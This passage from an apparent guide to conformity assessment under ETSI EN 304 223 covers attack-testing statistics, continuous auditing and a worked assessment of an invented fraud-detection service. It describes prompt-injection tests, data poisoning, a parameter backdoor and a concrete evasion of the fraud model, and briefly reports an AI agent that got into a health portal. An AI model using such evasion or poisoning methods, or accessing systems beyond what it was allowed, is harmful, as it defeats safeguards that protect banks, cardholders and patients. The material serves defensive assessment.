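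The formulas assume independent trials, and tests of language models often violate this assumption. A tester who writes 10 attacks and has a program reword each one 100 times has 1,000 trials, but they may all fail for the same few reasons. The correct bound could then be closer to the 26% for 10 independent trials than to the 0.3% for 1,000. A model's answers to the same prompt can also vary by chance. An attack that works in 10% of runs has a 41% chance of working at least once in five, so the tester should repeat each attack and report how often it works.

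The other problem, which more trials cannot solve, is that both calculations describe only the population of attacks from which the tester drew the sample. A thousand failed rewordings do not show whether text hidden in an image would also fail. Attackers also look for whatever works and keep using it, rather than picking at random from the tester's list. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did this against defences with reported attack success rates near zero.

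### What a tester can report

A successful attack is the strongest result a tester can get. If others can repeat it, testers need no statistics to conclude that the system did not withstand that attack, whatever the success rate was. Whether the system therefore fails provision 5.1.2-2 depends on the criterion.

A failed attack needs more explanation. A finding on the phishing company's assistant might read like this:

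"Two testers with an ordinary customer account spent four days trying to make version 4.2 of the assistant forward a confidential message. They wrote 60 separate attacks and revised each one up to 20 times after seeing the response. None succeeded. If these attacks are a fair sample of what such testers would write, the success rate is below 4.9% with 95% confidence. The testers did not try instructions in images or attachments, and had no access to the model's parameters."

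The bound uses 60 trials rather than 1,200 because revisions of the same attack are not independent. Readers worried about attachments can see immediately that the test does not help them.

For 5.1.2-2, the tester can report that the system met a stated criterion, along with who set it and when. No amount of testing supports the broader claim that the system withstands adversarial attacks, because that claim covers every attack, including those not yet invented. If the company has no criterion, the tester should still report the success rates but leave the provision undecided, because a pass mark chosen after seeing the results would make the tester's opinion look like a measurement.

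## From individual checks to an overall verdict

A company conforms to EN 304 223 if it meets every mandatory provision that applies to it. This rule is enough when every finding is a clear pass or fail, but it doesn't settle what to conclude when the evidence on one provision is inconclusive, or how long a verdict stays valid for a model that the company retrains every week. The answers would naturally belong in TS 104 216, the conformance specification that EN 304 223 cites for the evaluation method.

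### The status of the conformance specification

In January 2026, techUK described TS 104 216 as "currently in development" in a notice that WiredGov republished. It is unclear whether ETSI has published it since. On 1 July 2026, the responsible ETSI committee's web page, *TC SAI*, showed four documents, none of them TS 104 216. But the page shows only a selection, so this is weak evidence that the specification was still unfinished.

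Neither page describes the method, the types of evidence, the verdicts or the treatment of 5.1.2-2 (the duty to withstand attacks). An assessor should look up TS 104 216 in ETSI's online catalogue before starting work. A customer whose supplier reports a result under it should ask for the version and date of the text.

ETSI's standard for internet-connected consumer devices, EN 303 645, also had to wait for its assessment specification. ETSI released the standard in June 2020 and, according to its slides from that year, planned to publish the specification, TS 103 701, in early 2021. TS 103 701 came out in August 2021, 14 months after the standard. The same interval would put TS 104 216 in February 2027. Until TS 104 216 appears, TS 103 701 is the closest model for an assessor.

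### How ETSI assesses consumer devices

In 2021, EN 303 645 had 33 requirements and 35 recommendations for products as different as smart locks and fitness trackers. TS 103 701 has a group of tests for each of them. Suppliers, testing laboratories and user organisations can apply it (ETSI, 2021). ETSI issued a second version of TS 103 701 in May 2025 (standard.md, *ETSI Mai 2025*, 2025). The procedure below follows the first version (ETSI, 2021), using an internet camera as the example.

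| Phase | Who acts | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identification | Supplier | Identifies the device | The camera's name and software version |
| 2. Conformance statement | Supplier | Answers "Yes", "No" or "N/A" for each provision | "Yes" to unique passwords |
| 3. Details for testing | Supplier | Describes how the device meets each provision marked "Yes" | How the factory generates passwords |
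| 4. Check of the statement | Laboratory | Looks for answers that the rules forbid or the facts contradict | "N/A" on updates, although the camera can update itself |
| 5. Assessment | Laboratory | Writes a test plan and runs the tests | Scans the camera for undocumented logins |
| 6. Overall verdict | Laboratory | Combines the results | Pass, fail or inconclusive |

The "laboratory" can be a department of the supplier, in which case the same company fills in the forms and judges them.

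Many provisions have both a conceptual and a functional test. The conceptual test compares the supplier's description with the provision, and the functional test compares the device or the supplier's processes with both. For passwords, the laboratory first assesses whether the described method would give every camera a different password. It then looks for logins that the supplier left out of the description and checks whether the actual passwords fit the described method. A supplier can therefore fail because its description is incomplete, even if the design it describes is sound.

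ETSI also defines two verbs used in the test instructions. To "check" is to make a simple comparison that needs no expertise, and to "assess" is to analyse something with an evaluator's expertise. Readers can therefore tell which results depend on the evaluator.

One failed test fails the whole group of tests for a provision, and one failed group fails the device. A test is inconclusive if the laboratory lacks something it needs to run it properly, such as a tool or information from the supplier. If no test fails but at least one is inconclusive, the overall verdict is inconclusive. The device passes only if every provision marked "Yes" passes and the conformance statement is valid.

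### Recommendations and conditions

A supplier can answer "No" to a recommendation and still pass if it gives a reason. The laboratory only has to check that a reason is given, so "too expensive" would be accepted. A "No" to a mandatory provision fails the device.

If a supplier answers "Yes" to a recommendation and the device fails it, the device fails overall, as it would with any other provision. But ETSI openly allows the supplier to withdraw the claim, add a reason, and get a pass from the same test results. It points out that publishing the conformance statement with the verdict gives suppliers an incentive to claim more recommendations. If the supplier publishes only the verdict, a customer can't distinguish a camera that follows all 35 recommendations from one that follows none.

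A supplier can mark a provision "N/A" only if the provision is conditional, and must justify doing so. The laboratory looks for signs that the condition is in fact met, for example in the user manual, and can revise its view if later tests reveal such a sign. A false "N/A" invalidates the whole statement, and the device fails, which strongly deters suppliers from excluding provisions for convenience.

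The method does not prescribe tools or detailed steps, and ETSI leaves the laboratory's competence and the publication of results to whoever runs an assessment scheme. BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, states in *Consumer IoT* that TS 103 701 makes results comparable. But BSI also had to write *Amendments for Conformance Assessments based on ETSI EN 303 645/TS 103 701*, because both ETSI documents were too generic to apply as they stood. TS 104 216 will probably need a national supplement for AI too, since TS 103 701 needed one for devices such as cameras and light bulbs even though it has tests for every provision.

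### What carries over to AI

The conformance statement also works well for EN 304 223, which mixes mandatory, conditional and advisory provisions too. A company that has to account for each one can't quietly skip any. Part of the statement for the phishing filter might look like this.

| Provision | Answer | Details supplied | Assessor's first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2, withstanding attacks | Yes | Threat table, defences, and a limit of 5% on reworded phishing emails that get through | Confirm that the limit predates the tests |
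| 5.2.2-2, controls on the API | Yes | Query limits and alarm settings | Try the limits with a second account |
| 5.2.3-2, poorly documented components | N/A | The supplier's documentation of the language model | See whether it covers training data and known failures |
| 5.2.5-2.1, independent testers | No | "Our own staff test the filter" | Record a departure from advice |

The pairing of conceptual and functional tests also carries over, roughly as a record check followed by a system test.

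ETSI expects a device's supplier to be the laboratory's point of contact and to coordinate with component makers. That arrangement does not carry over to the phishing company, which can't make a language model provider open its training records. The company needs a separate statement for each role, or evidence from the provider that someone else has assessed. Such evidence could be judged by the rule in TS 103 701 that an existing certificate can replace a group of tests if its scope fits and its own tests served the same purposes and were as thorough. A provider's report on how its model handles rude questions would not meet the scope condition for an assistant that can send email.

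Pass criteria are a harder problem. A tester knows what to look for under a requirement such as "unique per device", but not under "withstand adversarial AI attacks". For consumer devices, ETSI narrowed the task by excluding highly targeted and sophisticated attacks and describing a baseline attacker in an annex. TS 104 216 could do the same for AI. This would define the attacker and their level of effort, leaving only the choice of attacks and the pass mark to be decided.

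Without such choices, a tester has no criterion for 5.1.2-2. Under the verdict rules of TS 103 701, the finding is then inconclusive because the tester lacks something needed for the test, and the overall verdict is also inconclusive if nothing else fails. Since 5.1.2-2 is mandatory for every Developer and System Operator, none of them could pass without first setting a criterion. This is awkward and strict, but a pass would otherwise cover a provision that nobody had tested.

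Finally, a camera may run the same software version for months, while the phishing filter gets a new version every week. TS 103 701 recommends testing the latest version but gives little guidance for when that version has been replaced.

### Continuous auditing

A newer specification, TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (ETSI, 2026), deals with systems that keep changing. Software repeatedly measures the system and compares each result with a threshold. The specification does not cite the baseline standard, EN 304 223. A company can use this method with any law, standard, internal policy or customer demand from which it can derive measurements, so the company would have to choose EN 304 223 as its source.

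ETSI defines three roles. The *auditee*, usually the provider, is responsible for the AI system. The *auditing party* judges the results, and the *entity for attestation* tells others whether the system conforms. The kind of assessment determines who fills the last two roles.

| Kind of assessment | Auditing party | Who attests |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The auditee | The auditee |
| Third-party assessment | An independent outside body | Usually the same body |
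| Certification | An accredited certification body | The same body, by issuing a certificate |

In all three, the auditee defines the scope, leads the choice of measurements and runs the software that collects the evidence. An outside auditor starts from these choices and can verify or reject them. ETSI envisages a "living certificate" that a certification body renews or revokes automatically as data arrive, which would be no more reliable than the data the auditee supplies.

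### From a requirement to a number

ETSI calls translating requirements into measurements *operationalisation*. The company collects the requirements that apply, sorts them under qualities such as robustness or privacy, and identifies the risks to each quality. For each risk it does not accept, it writes a measurable requirement. It then chooses a metric with a unit and threshold, a measurement method and a measurement frequency. It must justify the threshold based on the system's intended use.

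One of ETSI's examples is an assistant that summarises customers' support tickets and might leak personal data. The requirement is that no readable personal data appear in answers or logs. The metric is the share of outputs and log entries in which a scanner finds such data, and the threshold is 0.5%. The company runs the scan weekly and whenever it deploys a new version, and keeps the evidence for 180 days. In the sample report, the scanner finds personal data in 0.3% of entries, so the system is "conformant".

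The threshold is above zero, although the requirement was zero. ETSI reasonably argues that a limit of zero would often be impractical because scanners raise false alarms. But scanners also miss leaks, and if this one catches 60% of them and raises no false alarms, the true rate is 0.5%, which is exactly the limit. ETSI requires companies to identify these sources of uncertainty, and a reader of the report should ask for that analysis as well as the result.

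The other example is a model that forecasts demand for a retailer. The company monitors whether recent data still resemble the training data, using the population stability index. The usual formula is

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the training data in group i and qᵢ is the share of recent data in the same group. Suppose cheap, mid-priced and expensive products made up 50%, 30% and 20% of sales in training and now make up 30%, 30% and 40%. The three terms are 0.10, 0 and 0.14, so the index is 0.24. ETSI's company set its threshold at 0.20. In the sample report the index is 0.27, and the system becomes "non-conformant (temporary)" with eight days to retrain the model.

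This index would be poor at detecting poisoning. If attackers report real phishing emails to the filter as safe, only the labels are wrong, so an index calculated from the emails alone would not change.

### Frequency, triggers and status

The company sets how often each requirement is assessed, such as daily for the retailer's data. An assessment also runs each time the company deploys a new model, and after unplanned events such as a marked change in the data, a fall in performance or a security anomaly.

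Interested parties, such as customers or regulators, review and approve the method at the start, and again only when the system, its data or the requirements change significantly. The company has to decide whether weekly retraining counts as a significant change. It could reasonably treat retraining on data from the usual source as routine, and a new data source or a new function as significant.

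If the results meet the thresholds, the system receives or keeps its conformity status. Otherwise, the auditing process revokes or adjusts that status. ETSI lists three statuses, "compliant", "partially compliant" and "non-compliant", but none covers a measurement that failed to run. A company should add "inconclusive" from TS 103 701, because a broken scanner could otherwise leave an earlier "compliant" in place.

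### One audit or many for a retrained model

The phishing company trains 52 versions of its filter a year. An annual audit with system tests covers one of them, and its result holds for the other 51 only if retraining changes nothing important. Poisoned reports could change the filter's behaviour significantly within a week. Continuous auditing is clearly better here, but only for provisions that a company can measure numerically.

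| Provision | Possible measurement | When |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.3-4, notice before model updates | Share of updates with an earlier notice, which has to be 100% | At each update |
| 5.4.2-1, logging | Share of scripted actions that appear in the logs | Daily |
| 5.2.1-4.1, checks on data | Share of planted false reports that reach a test copy's training set | At each retraining |
| 5.1.2-2, withstanding attacks | Share of a set of attack emails that get through | At each retraining |
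| 5.1.2-1, "thorough" assessment before building | None | Once, by a person |

ETSI assumes that companies can consistently interpret the requirements they select and can turn them into measurements for any type of AI system. The last row is a counterexample, because someone has to read the assessment to judge whether it is thorough.

Repeating the same attack test every week becomes misleading if the company adds the test emails to its training data. The filter will learn to recognise those emails and its results will improve, while attackers move on to other wording. The company should keep the test emails out of training and have people write new attacks several times a year.

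Chance also matters more when tests are frequent. Suppose the filter lets through 4% of attack emails, the limit is 5%, and the company tests 200 emails a week. Sampling error alone would push the result above 5% in about 18% of weeks, so the filter would lose its status about nine times a year without having changed. With 2,000 emails a week, this would happen in about 1% of weeks. A company that can't test that many could require a second test before revoking the status, but it would then react later to a real decline.

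Cost is the main objection to continuous auditing. ETSI requires monitoring infrastructure, people who can turn requirements into metrics, and a named owner for the risks of each system. A charity whose chatbot changes twice a year would do better with an ordinary assessment after each change. The phishing company would do best with a full assessment once a year and after major changes, and automatic measurements in between.

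An advantage of TS 104 008, even for a single audit, is that the company has to state and justify its thresholds, and others have to approve them, before any results exist. 5.1.2-2 needs this procedure, which takes no special software.

### Self-declaration or an outside assessor

ETSI notes that a laboratory's competence strongly affects whether its results are valid. But competent testers aren't necessarily independent. The company's engineers may be the most competent people to test its phishing filter, but they would also be choosing the pass mark for their own work.

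A company with a limited budget for outside assessment should therefore spend it on the judgements that its own interest could sway. These include the criterion for 5.1.2-2, the risks it has decided to tolerate under 5.1.3-1.3, and any "N/A" that rests on opinion. It can check hashes and update notices itself, because anyone can repeat those checks.

Hiring an outside assessor does not guarantee a good assessment. In September 2025, the UK government was still considering how to support a high-quality market for third-party AI assurance (DSIT, *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, 2025). A customer should ask an assessor for earlier reports on similar systems and find out who paid for those reports.

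### A single verdict or a profile

A claim of conformity has to be all-or-nothing, which makes the overall verdict sensitive to small errors. Suppose all 49 mandatory provisions apply, the company meets every one, and the assessor wrongly fails a provision 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong failure is

1 − 0.98⁴⁹ ≈ 63%

An assessor should therefore have a second person review every failure before issuing the verdict.

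A customer learns much more from a profile, which lists the result for each provision. Two companies might both fail, one because it announced an update a day late and the other because its assistant forwards confidential mail to strangers. The profile shows this difference, as well as which recommendations each company follows. But few people will read 72 lines, and a company can advertise only the good ones.

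An average score would be the worst choice, because a company that meets 48 of 49 provisions would score 98% even if the one it fails is the duty to withstand attacks. The best report has a one-word verdict at the top, the failed and inconclusive provisions directly below, and the full profile attached.

### Inconclusive findings

The assessor should not record an inconclusive finding as a pass or a fail. The next step depends on why the finding was inconclusive.

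| Reason | Next step |
|---|---|
| The company has not supplied the details | Set a deadline, and report a refusal as a refusal |
| Nobody set a pass mark | Agree on one, then run new tests |
| The sample was too small | Run more trials |
| Another company does not permit the test | Ask for its own evidence, and state what remains untested |

Under TS 103 701, missing information can lead to an inconclusive verdict, so a supplier that expects to fail a test has a motive to withhold details. A customer should treat a refusal to provide them as a reason not to buy, even though the assessor can't call it a failure.

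### How a verdict can mislead

A correct verdict can still mislead a customer. The phishing company could truthfully report that its filter passed while leaving out the email assistant, which is the part that can send messages. Similarly, the report on ETSI's support ticket assistant lists the EU's data protection and AI laws next to the word "conformant", although the only evidence is one leak rate. A reader could easily think the verdict covers far more than the company measured.

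| What the customer reads | What it can hide | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| "The system conforms" | The assessor examined only some components | The system boundary and the reasons for exclusions |
| "Assessed in March" | The company has replaced the model since | The version assessed and the version in use |
| "All applicable provisions met" | The company marked difficult provisions "N/A" | Each "N/A" with its justification |
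| "All thresholds met" | The company chose loose thresholds, or changed them after a failure | The thresholds, their dates and earlier results |
| "Independently assessed" | The assessor only read reports that the company wrote | A list of the tests that the assessor ran |

An outdated version is the easiest of these problems to prevent. The verdict should name the version and an expiry date, and list the changes that would end it sooner. For the phishing company, these might include a new language model, a new source of training data and any new permission for the assistant. If the company starts letting the assistant open attachments in June, the verdict from March no longer applies.

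## A worked assessment of a fraud detection system

In one scenario in ETSI's guide, a mid-size software company picks an open-access classifier, trains it on more data, and hosts it as a service that flags fraudulent payments. The system uses only transaction data, such as the amount and the time. The assessment below adds detail to this scenario. The company, its customers, its records and all the figures are invented.

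Suppose 15 banks use the service. Fourteen send every payment to the company's API and receive a score between 0 and 1. The system flags payments that score 0.80 or more, and the banks' analysts decide whether to block them. The fifteenth bank runs a copy of the model on its own servers. In October 2026, an outside assessor examines version 7.3 of the hosted service against EN 304 223 V2.1.1.

### Roles, boundary and conditions

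| Organisation or person | Role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher of the classifier | Developer | It created the model |
| Software company | Developer, System Operator and Data Custodian | It adapted the model, hosts it and controls the training data |
| The 14 banks that use the API | Data Custodians | They control the payment data they send |
| The bank with its own copy | System Operator and Data Custodian | It deploys the model on its own servers |
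| Banks' fraud analysts | End-users | They work with the scores |
| Cardholders | Affected Entities | A wrong score can block their payments |

The 14 banks are a borderline case. ETSI defines a System Operator as an organisation responsible for embedding or deploying a system "within their infrastructure". A bank whose payment software automatically blocked every flagged payment would arguably fit that definition. Here the analysts decide whether to block a flagged payment, so the assessor treats the banks as customers.

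The boundary includes the model, the code that prepares its inputs, the API, the training pipeline and the analysts' dashboard. It excludes the banks' payment systems and the fifteenth bank's copy, which that bank has to test itself. It also excludes the publisher's original training, which the company cannot inspect.

| Condition | Provision | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The company uses an external component | 5.1.2-4 | Yes, the downloaded classifier |
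| The system interacts with other systems | 5.1.2-6 | Yes, the banks' payment systems |
| The company works with an external provider | 5.1.2-7 | Yes, a cloud provider |
| The model has functions that the system does not need | 5.1.3-1.2 | No, it only scores payments |
| The company cannot resolve a threat | 5.1.3-2 | Yes, as the evasion test shows |
| Human oversight is a risk control | 5.1.4-3 | Yes, the analysts' decisions |
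| Training data or weights could be confidential | 5.2.1-4.2 | Yes, both |
| Outsiders can use an API | 5.2.2-2 | Yes |
| A component is poorly documented or secured | 5.2.3-2 | No, the publisher documents its data, limits and safeguards |
| Others receive model components | 5.2.4-1.2 | Yes, the fifteenth bank |
| Some training data are public | 5.2.4-2 | Yes, a third of the records |
| The company transfers ownership of a model | 5.5.1-1 | No, the fifteenth bank has only a licence |
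| The company retires a model | 5.5.1-2 | Yes, it retired version 6 in July |

### Results for twelve provisions

A full assessment would cover every applicable provision. This one covers ten mandatory provisions and, in the last two rows, two advisory ones.

| Provision | Evidence | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.1-1, asset inventory | Register; cloud provider's bill | The register omits 1 of 47 components | Not met, then met on recheck |
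| 5.2.4-2, public training data | Source log; 60 sampled records | All 60 have a recorded source, method of collection and use | Met |
| 5.1.2-4, due diligence on the downloaded model | Risk assessment; scan results; a repeat scan | The company did both before adopting the model | Met |
| 5.2.3-3, re-running evaluations | Company's results; a repeat on 1,000 frauds | The company reran them and got a lower result than the publisher | Met |
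| 5.2.4-1.2, hashes | The six files that the fifteenth bank received | All six hashes match | Met |
| 5.2.2-2, attacks through the API | Test queries to each server | The main server has controls, but a forgotten one has none | Not met, then met on recheck |
| 5.2.2-5, incident and recovery plans | Plans; report on an exercise in May; a trial recovery | The team restores version 7.2 in 3 hours 40 minutes | Met |
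| 5.2.5-1, testing before release | Test reports; release history | A security test preceded each of this year's ten releases | Met |
| 5.2.5-2, testing before deployment | Log of the hosting team's tests | The team tested version 7.3 two days before it went live | Met |
| 5.1.2-2, withstanding attacks | 2,000 altered fraudulent payments | 180 get through, and the company had set no limit | Inconclusive |
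| 5.2.5-2.1, independent testers | Contracts; test reports | Outsiders test the API but not the model | Partial departure |
| 5.4.1-2, retesting after a major update | Release history | The company fully retested one of two major updates | Partial departure |

### A forgotten server

The company keeps a register of its models, as ETSI's guide suggests, but its cloud bill shows a server that is missing from the register. The company set up this server in the spring so that banks could try version 7 before switching to it. That was good practice, but nobody shut the server down afterwards.

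The main API accepts up to 50 queries a second from each bank. The limit has to be high because a bank sends every payment for scoring, but a thief with one bank's login could make 100,000 queries in 33 minutes. Monitoring therefore protects the model better than the limit does. ETSI recommends watching for "an unusual volume of high-risk transaction queries", and the company's software raises an alert after 400 queries with scores close to 0.80.

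The forgotten server has neither a limit nor alerts, and it still accepts the banks' logins. A fraudster who stole a login could practise there for weeks before attacking the live system. The company switches the server off and corrects the register, and the assessor rechecks both provisions. The report still mentions the original failures so that the banks learn that the company needed an outsider to find the server.

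### The downloaded model

For a third-party base model, ETSI recommends "tools to scan for vulnerabilities such as serialization attacks", in which a model file contains code that runs when somebody loads the file. The company scanned the classifier before adopting it, found nothing, and keeps the approved copy in an internal repository. The assessor also scans the classifier and finds nothing.

The scanner checks for malicious code, so it would miss a backdoor in the model's parameters, such as one that gives a low fraud score to any payment of exactly €417.13. The company lists this remaining risk in its risk assessment, and the assessor accepts that as due diligence.

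The publisher reports that the classifier catches 94% of fraud while wrongly flagging 1% of honest payments. When the company tested it on its own data at the same false alarm rate, it caught only 88%, and the assessor repeated the test and got 87%. The company meets provision 5.2.3-3, which requires it to rerun the evaluation but not to match the publisher's result. The lower detection rate was a good reason to train the model further.

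The company can reuse the evaluation later. In ETSI's example, a change in money laundering law makes some formerly normal payments suspicious, so the company reruns its evaluations to check whether the model is out of date.

### Why a recorded source does not prove clean data

ETSI advises the company to track its data sources by "logging the origin and preprocessing steps". Of the 1.2 million training records, 400,000 come from public data sets, and 5.2.4-2 covers only these. The assessor picks 60 of them at random and finds a complete entry for each. By the formula for tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the share of records without a source is

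1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

Up to about 19,500 public records could therefore still lack a source. A database query for empty fields would check all 400,000 records in seconds, so the sample is more useful for checking whether the entries are accurate.

Even a perfect log would not show that the data are clean. Suppose an attacker added 2,000 frauds, labelled as honest payments, to one of the public data sets before the company downloaded it, and the company correctly recorded the web address, the date and the use of the data. All 2,000 false records would have a recorded source, and an assessor who checked every log entry would find nothing wrong. A sample of 60 records would have only a 26% chance of including any of the false ones, and any that did appear would look like ordinary payments.

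Testing each public data set's effect on the model might reveal the poisoning, but that check belongs under 5.2.1-4.1.

### An alarm that works in one direction

The company's incident plan uses the trigger from ETSI's example, a 20% spike in fraud signals. The system normally flags 1,000 payments a day, so the team investigates if the number reaches 1,200. The plan allows four hours to restore an earlier version of the system, and the team does it in less time.

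However, an attack that helps fraudsters makes the model flag *fewer* payments. If poisoning hid 300 frauds a day, the number of flagged payments would fall from 1,000 to 700 and nobody would investigate. The assessor recommends adding an alarm for sudden falls, and another for frauds that cardholders report but the model missed. The company still meets provision 5.2.2-5, because it does not specify what a plan has to detect. The gap would matter more under 5.2.1-3, which requires recovery plans to account for attacks on AI.

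### The evasion test

ETSI advises the company to "test against evasion attacks highlighted in the threat model". The company's engineers did so by changing only the amount in 500 fraudulent payments, and 10 (2%) got through. The assessor runs a broader test with 2,000 fraudulent payments that version 7.3 catches, each from a different card and none from the training data.

The alterations have to be ones that a fraudster could make. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), a paper on attacks against card fraud detectors, assumes that fraudsters choose the features of a transaction, such as its amount, but cannot change fixed features of the card. Detectors also use totals and averages from the history of the card and the payment terminal, which fraudsters would find hard to reconstruct. The assessor sets these limits:

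| Feature | Can the fraudster change it? | Limit in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Yes | At least 60% of the original, so that the fraud still pays |
| Time | Yes | Up to 48 hours later |
| Shop | Yes | One that sells similar goods |
| Card's country and age | No | No change |
| Card's recent spending and number of payments | Only by making payments | The system recalculates them |

The last row prevents an unrealistic result. A fraudster who splits a €900 payment into three of €300 makes each payment smaller but also raises the number of payments on the card that day.

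Researchers differ on whether an altered payment also has to look legitimate to a person. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) describes a study of insurance fraud in which the attacks were designed to escape human investigators' notice. *FRAUD-RLA* drops this condition for card payments because investigators see only the most likely frauds. The assessor drops it too, since the banks' analysts see only flagged payments.

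Fraudsters also can't practise on a live fraud detector without making real payments, because every query is one. The assessor therefore uses a substitute model to help choose one alteration for each fraud, and submits it once. An attacker with access to the forgotten server could have done better. One of the frauds, a €900 phone order at 3 a.m., originally scored 0.91. When the assessor changes it to €560 and 2 p.m. the next day, it scores 0.77 and gets through.

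Of the 2,000 altered payments, 180 (9%) get through, with a 95% interval of 7.8% to 10.3%. The assessor finds the same weakness that ETSI mentions in its example of test results worth sharing, "a lower rate of rejecting evasion attacks" when the cardholder has used the merchant before.

| Where the altered payment goes | Payments | Get through | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop the cardholder has used before | 500 | 110 | 22% |
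| A new shop | 1,500 | 70 | 4.7% |
| All shops | 2,000 | 180 | 9% |

Fraudsters can't see a cardholder's history, but they can guess that many people have bought something from the largest online shops.

### Two careful assessors, opposite verdicts

The company never decided how many altered frauds it would tolerate. Suppose two assessors, Ines and Tomas, each choose a limit for 5.1.2-2.

Ines does not expect the model to stop every attack. She tests the banks' previous rule-based filter on the same 2,000 payments, and 24% get through. She considers 10% a demanding limit by comparison. The model lets 9% through, so she finds that the company meets the provision.

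Tomas considers what a fraudster could earn. With 1,000 stolen cards and €500 a payment, a 9% success rate brings in €45,000. A fraudster who managed to use only shops the cardholders know would make €110,000. Tomas thinks a product sold to stop fraud should do better, and sets the limit at a 5% success rate. The whole interval is above 5%, so he finds that the company does not meet the provision.

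Ines and Tomas have both read the standard correctly and done the arithmetic correctly. They could disagree even if both used the 10% limit, because the interval extends to 10.3%. Ines could rely on the estimate of 9%, while Tomas could object that the test has not ruled out a rate above 10%. A test of 4,000 payments with the same success rate would settle that point, since the upper end of the interval would fall to 9.9%. They could still disagree about whether the limit should be 5% or 10%, and whether the average matters more than the weakest group.

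The assessor therefore records the provision as inconclusive. The banks would bear much of the loss, so they should have a say in the limit, and they would be wise to set both an overall limit and one for known shops. Once the limits are set, the assessor can run a new test with new payments. Whatever the verdict on 5.1.2-2, provision 5.1.3-2 requires the company to tell the banks about the weakness if it cannot fix it. For this scenario, ETSI suggests that operators monitor inputs for suspicious patterns in real time.

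### The two recommendations

The company pays an outside firm to test its website and API, but its own engineers test the model. ETSI suggests that outside testers also cover the relevant threats in the OWASP AI Exchange, an online guide to AI security. The company does not do this because of cost. Its engineers' result of 2% shows the risk of testing the model in-house, because they had not thought of changing the time or the shop.

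For 5.4.1-2, ETSI recommends robustness tests after "major retraining of the model with some new datasets". The company retrains every month and counts a new data source as a major update. It fully retested version 7.0. Version 7.2 also had a new data source but got only the short automatic test that every release gets. That test satisfies 5.2.5-1, which does not specify how thorough a test must be, but it does not meet the recommendation for 5.4.1-2.

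The company's next release is due in November, a month after the assessment, and the evasion result will then apply to a model that the 14 banks no longer use.

### What would change for a shop's chatbot

ETSI's guide also describes a small shop that builds a chatbot on another firm's language model to recommend products and track orders. The shop is a Developer and a System Operator, but the model's provider has much of the evidence. The shop cannot sample the provider's training records, so it can document only the public data that its chatbot looks up. It shares no model files, so the provision on hashes does not apply. The most important attack test is whether one customer can get the chatbot to reveal another customer's order. A success rate of 9% would be indefensible here, and the shop can prevent such leaks by having its order system release only the logged-in customer's orders. Somebody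 still has to set a limit on the success rate of attacks that make the chatbot promise a false discount. The shop should also retest whenever it moves to a new major version of the language model, and the provider may decide when that happens.

### What the company can publish

The fraud detection company could truthfully publish this statement:

"In October 2026, an outside assessor checked version 7.3 of our hosted fraud detection service against 12 of the 72 provisions of ETSI EN 304 223 V2.1.1. Ten of the 12 are mandatory. We met nine of these, but two only after we shut down a forgotten server. The assessor reached no verdict on the tenth, 5.1.2-2, which requires the system to withstand attacks, because we had set no limit in advance. When the assessor altered 2,000 frauds that the service normally catches, 180 (9%) got through, and the rate was higher for some kinds of payment. We only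 partly follow the two recommendations, on independent testers and on retesting after major updates. We do not claim conformity with the whole standard, and these results do not cover later versions or copies that customers run themselves."

The statement leaves out the 22% rate for known shops because publishing it would help fraudsters. The company should give the banks that figure in confidence.

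This statement would overclaim: "Our AI is certified to the European standard EN 304 223 and withstands adversarial attacks." Nobody has certified the system, the assessor did not check the other 39 mandatory provisions, and 180 attacks succeeded.

A subtler way to overstate the result would be to say, "An independent assessor found that we meet every mandatory provision on which it reached a verdict." This is true, but a bank reading it would not learn that the one mandatory provision without a verdict concerns attacks by fraudsters.

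## What a claim of conformity is worth in law and procurement

Even if the fraud detection company fixed every fault and could truthfully claim conformity with the whole of EN 304 223, it would gain no special legal status in the UK or the EU. No law in either place requires conformity, and regulators don't have to accept it as proof that a company has met its legal duties. The claim matters mostly to customers, who can write the standard into a contract and hold the company to its claim.

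### The position in UK law

DSIT's *AI cyber security* (2025) describes the UK code as voluntary, and a legal guide by Long, Blythe and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still does. A hospital does not break the law by ignoring the code. If its chatbot leaks patients' records, the hospital has to answer for the leak under data protection law whether or not it followed the code. Evidence it collected to show that it followed the code could help it argue that its precautions were appropriate, but a regulator could disagree.

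The UK does certify other kinds of security. Cyber Essentials, a government scheme described in DSIT's *Cyber security codes of practice*, covers five basic controls. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI and Cybersecurity Under the Spotlight*, the government has also produced a self-assessment form for its separate code on software security, which vendors can give to customers, and is creating a certification scheme for that code. There is no sign of a form or a scheme for the AI code. In 2024 the government rejected a similar form for AI companies because of the burden and the possible liability, though it has produced one for software.

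The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's 2025 roadmap on third-party assurance might lead to better assessors. However, the government's website now labels it as a publication of the previous government, so it is an uncertain guide to current policy.

The government's latest plans for legislation concern incidents more than baseline security. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, argued in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October 2026, that the government cannot rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, proposes using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services such as hospitals, and looking at ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses. It also promises support for "AI verification",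 meaning checks on companies' claims about how they developed and tested their systems. None of these measures would require anyone to follow the code or EN 304 223.

A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI security incidents, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the House of Commons considered the House of Lords' changes to the Bill on 24 November. Secondary legislation would be a natural place to refer to a technical standard, so the consultation will be worth reading for companies that supply essential services.

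Conformity with EN 304 223 would only partly prepare a company for such duties. In *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks says that mandatory reporting will have little effect unless companies monitor their AI agents while they run. Her example is an OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal, an incident that took months to detect and disclose. EN 304 223 requires operators to keep logs but only recommends analysing them. A hospital could therefore conform and still discover an incident too late to report it promptly.

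### Why a European Standard is not automatically harmonised

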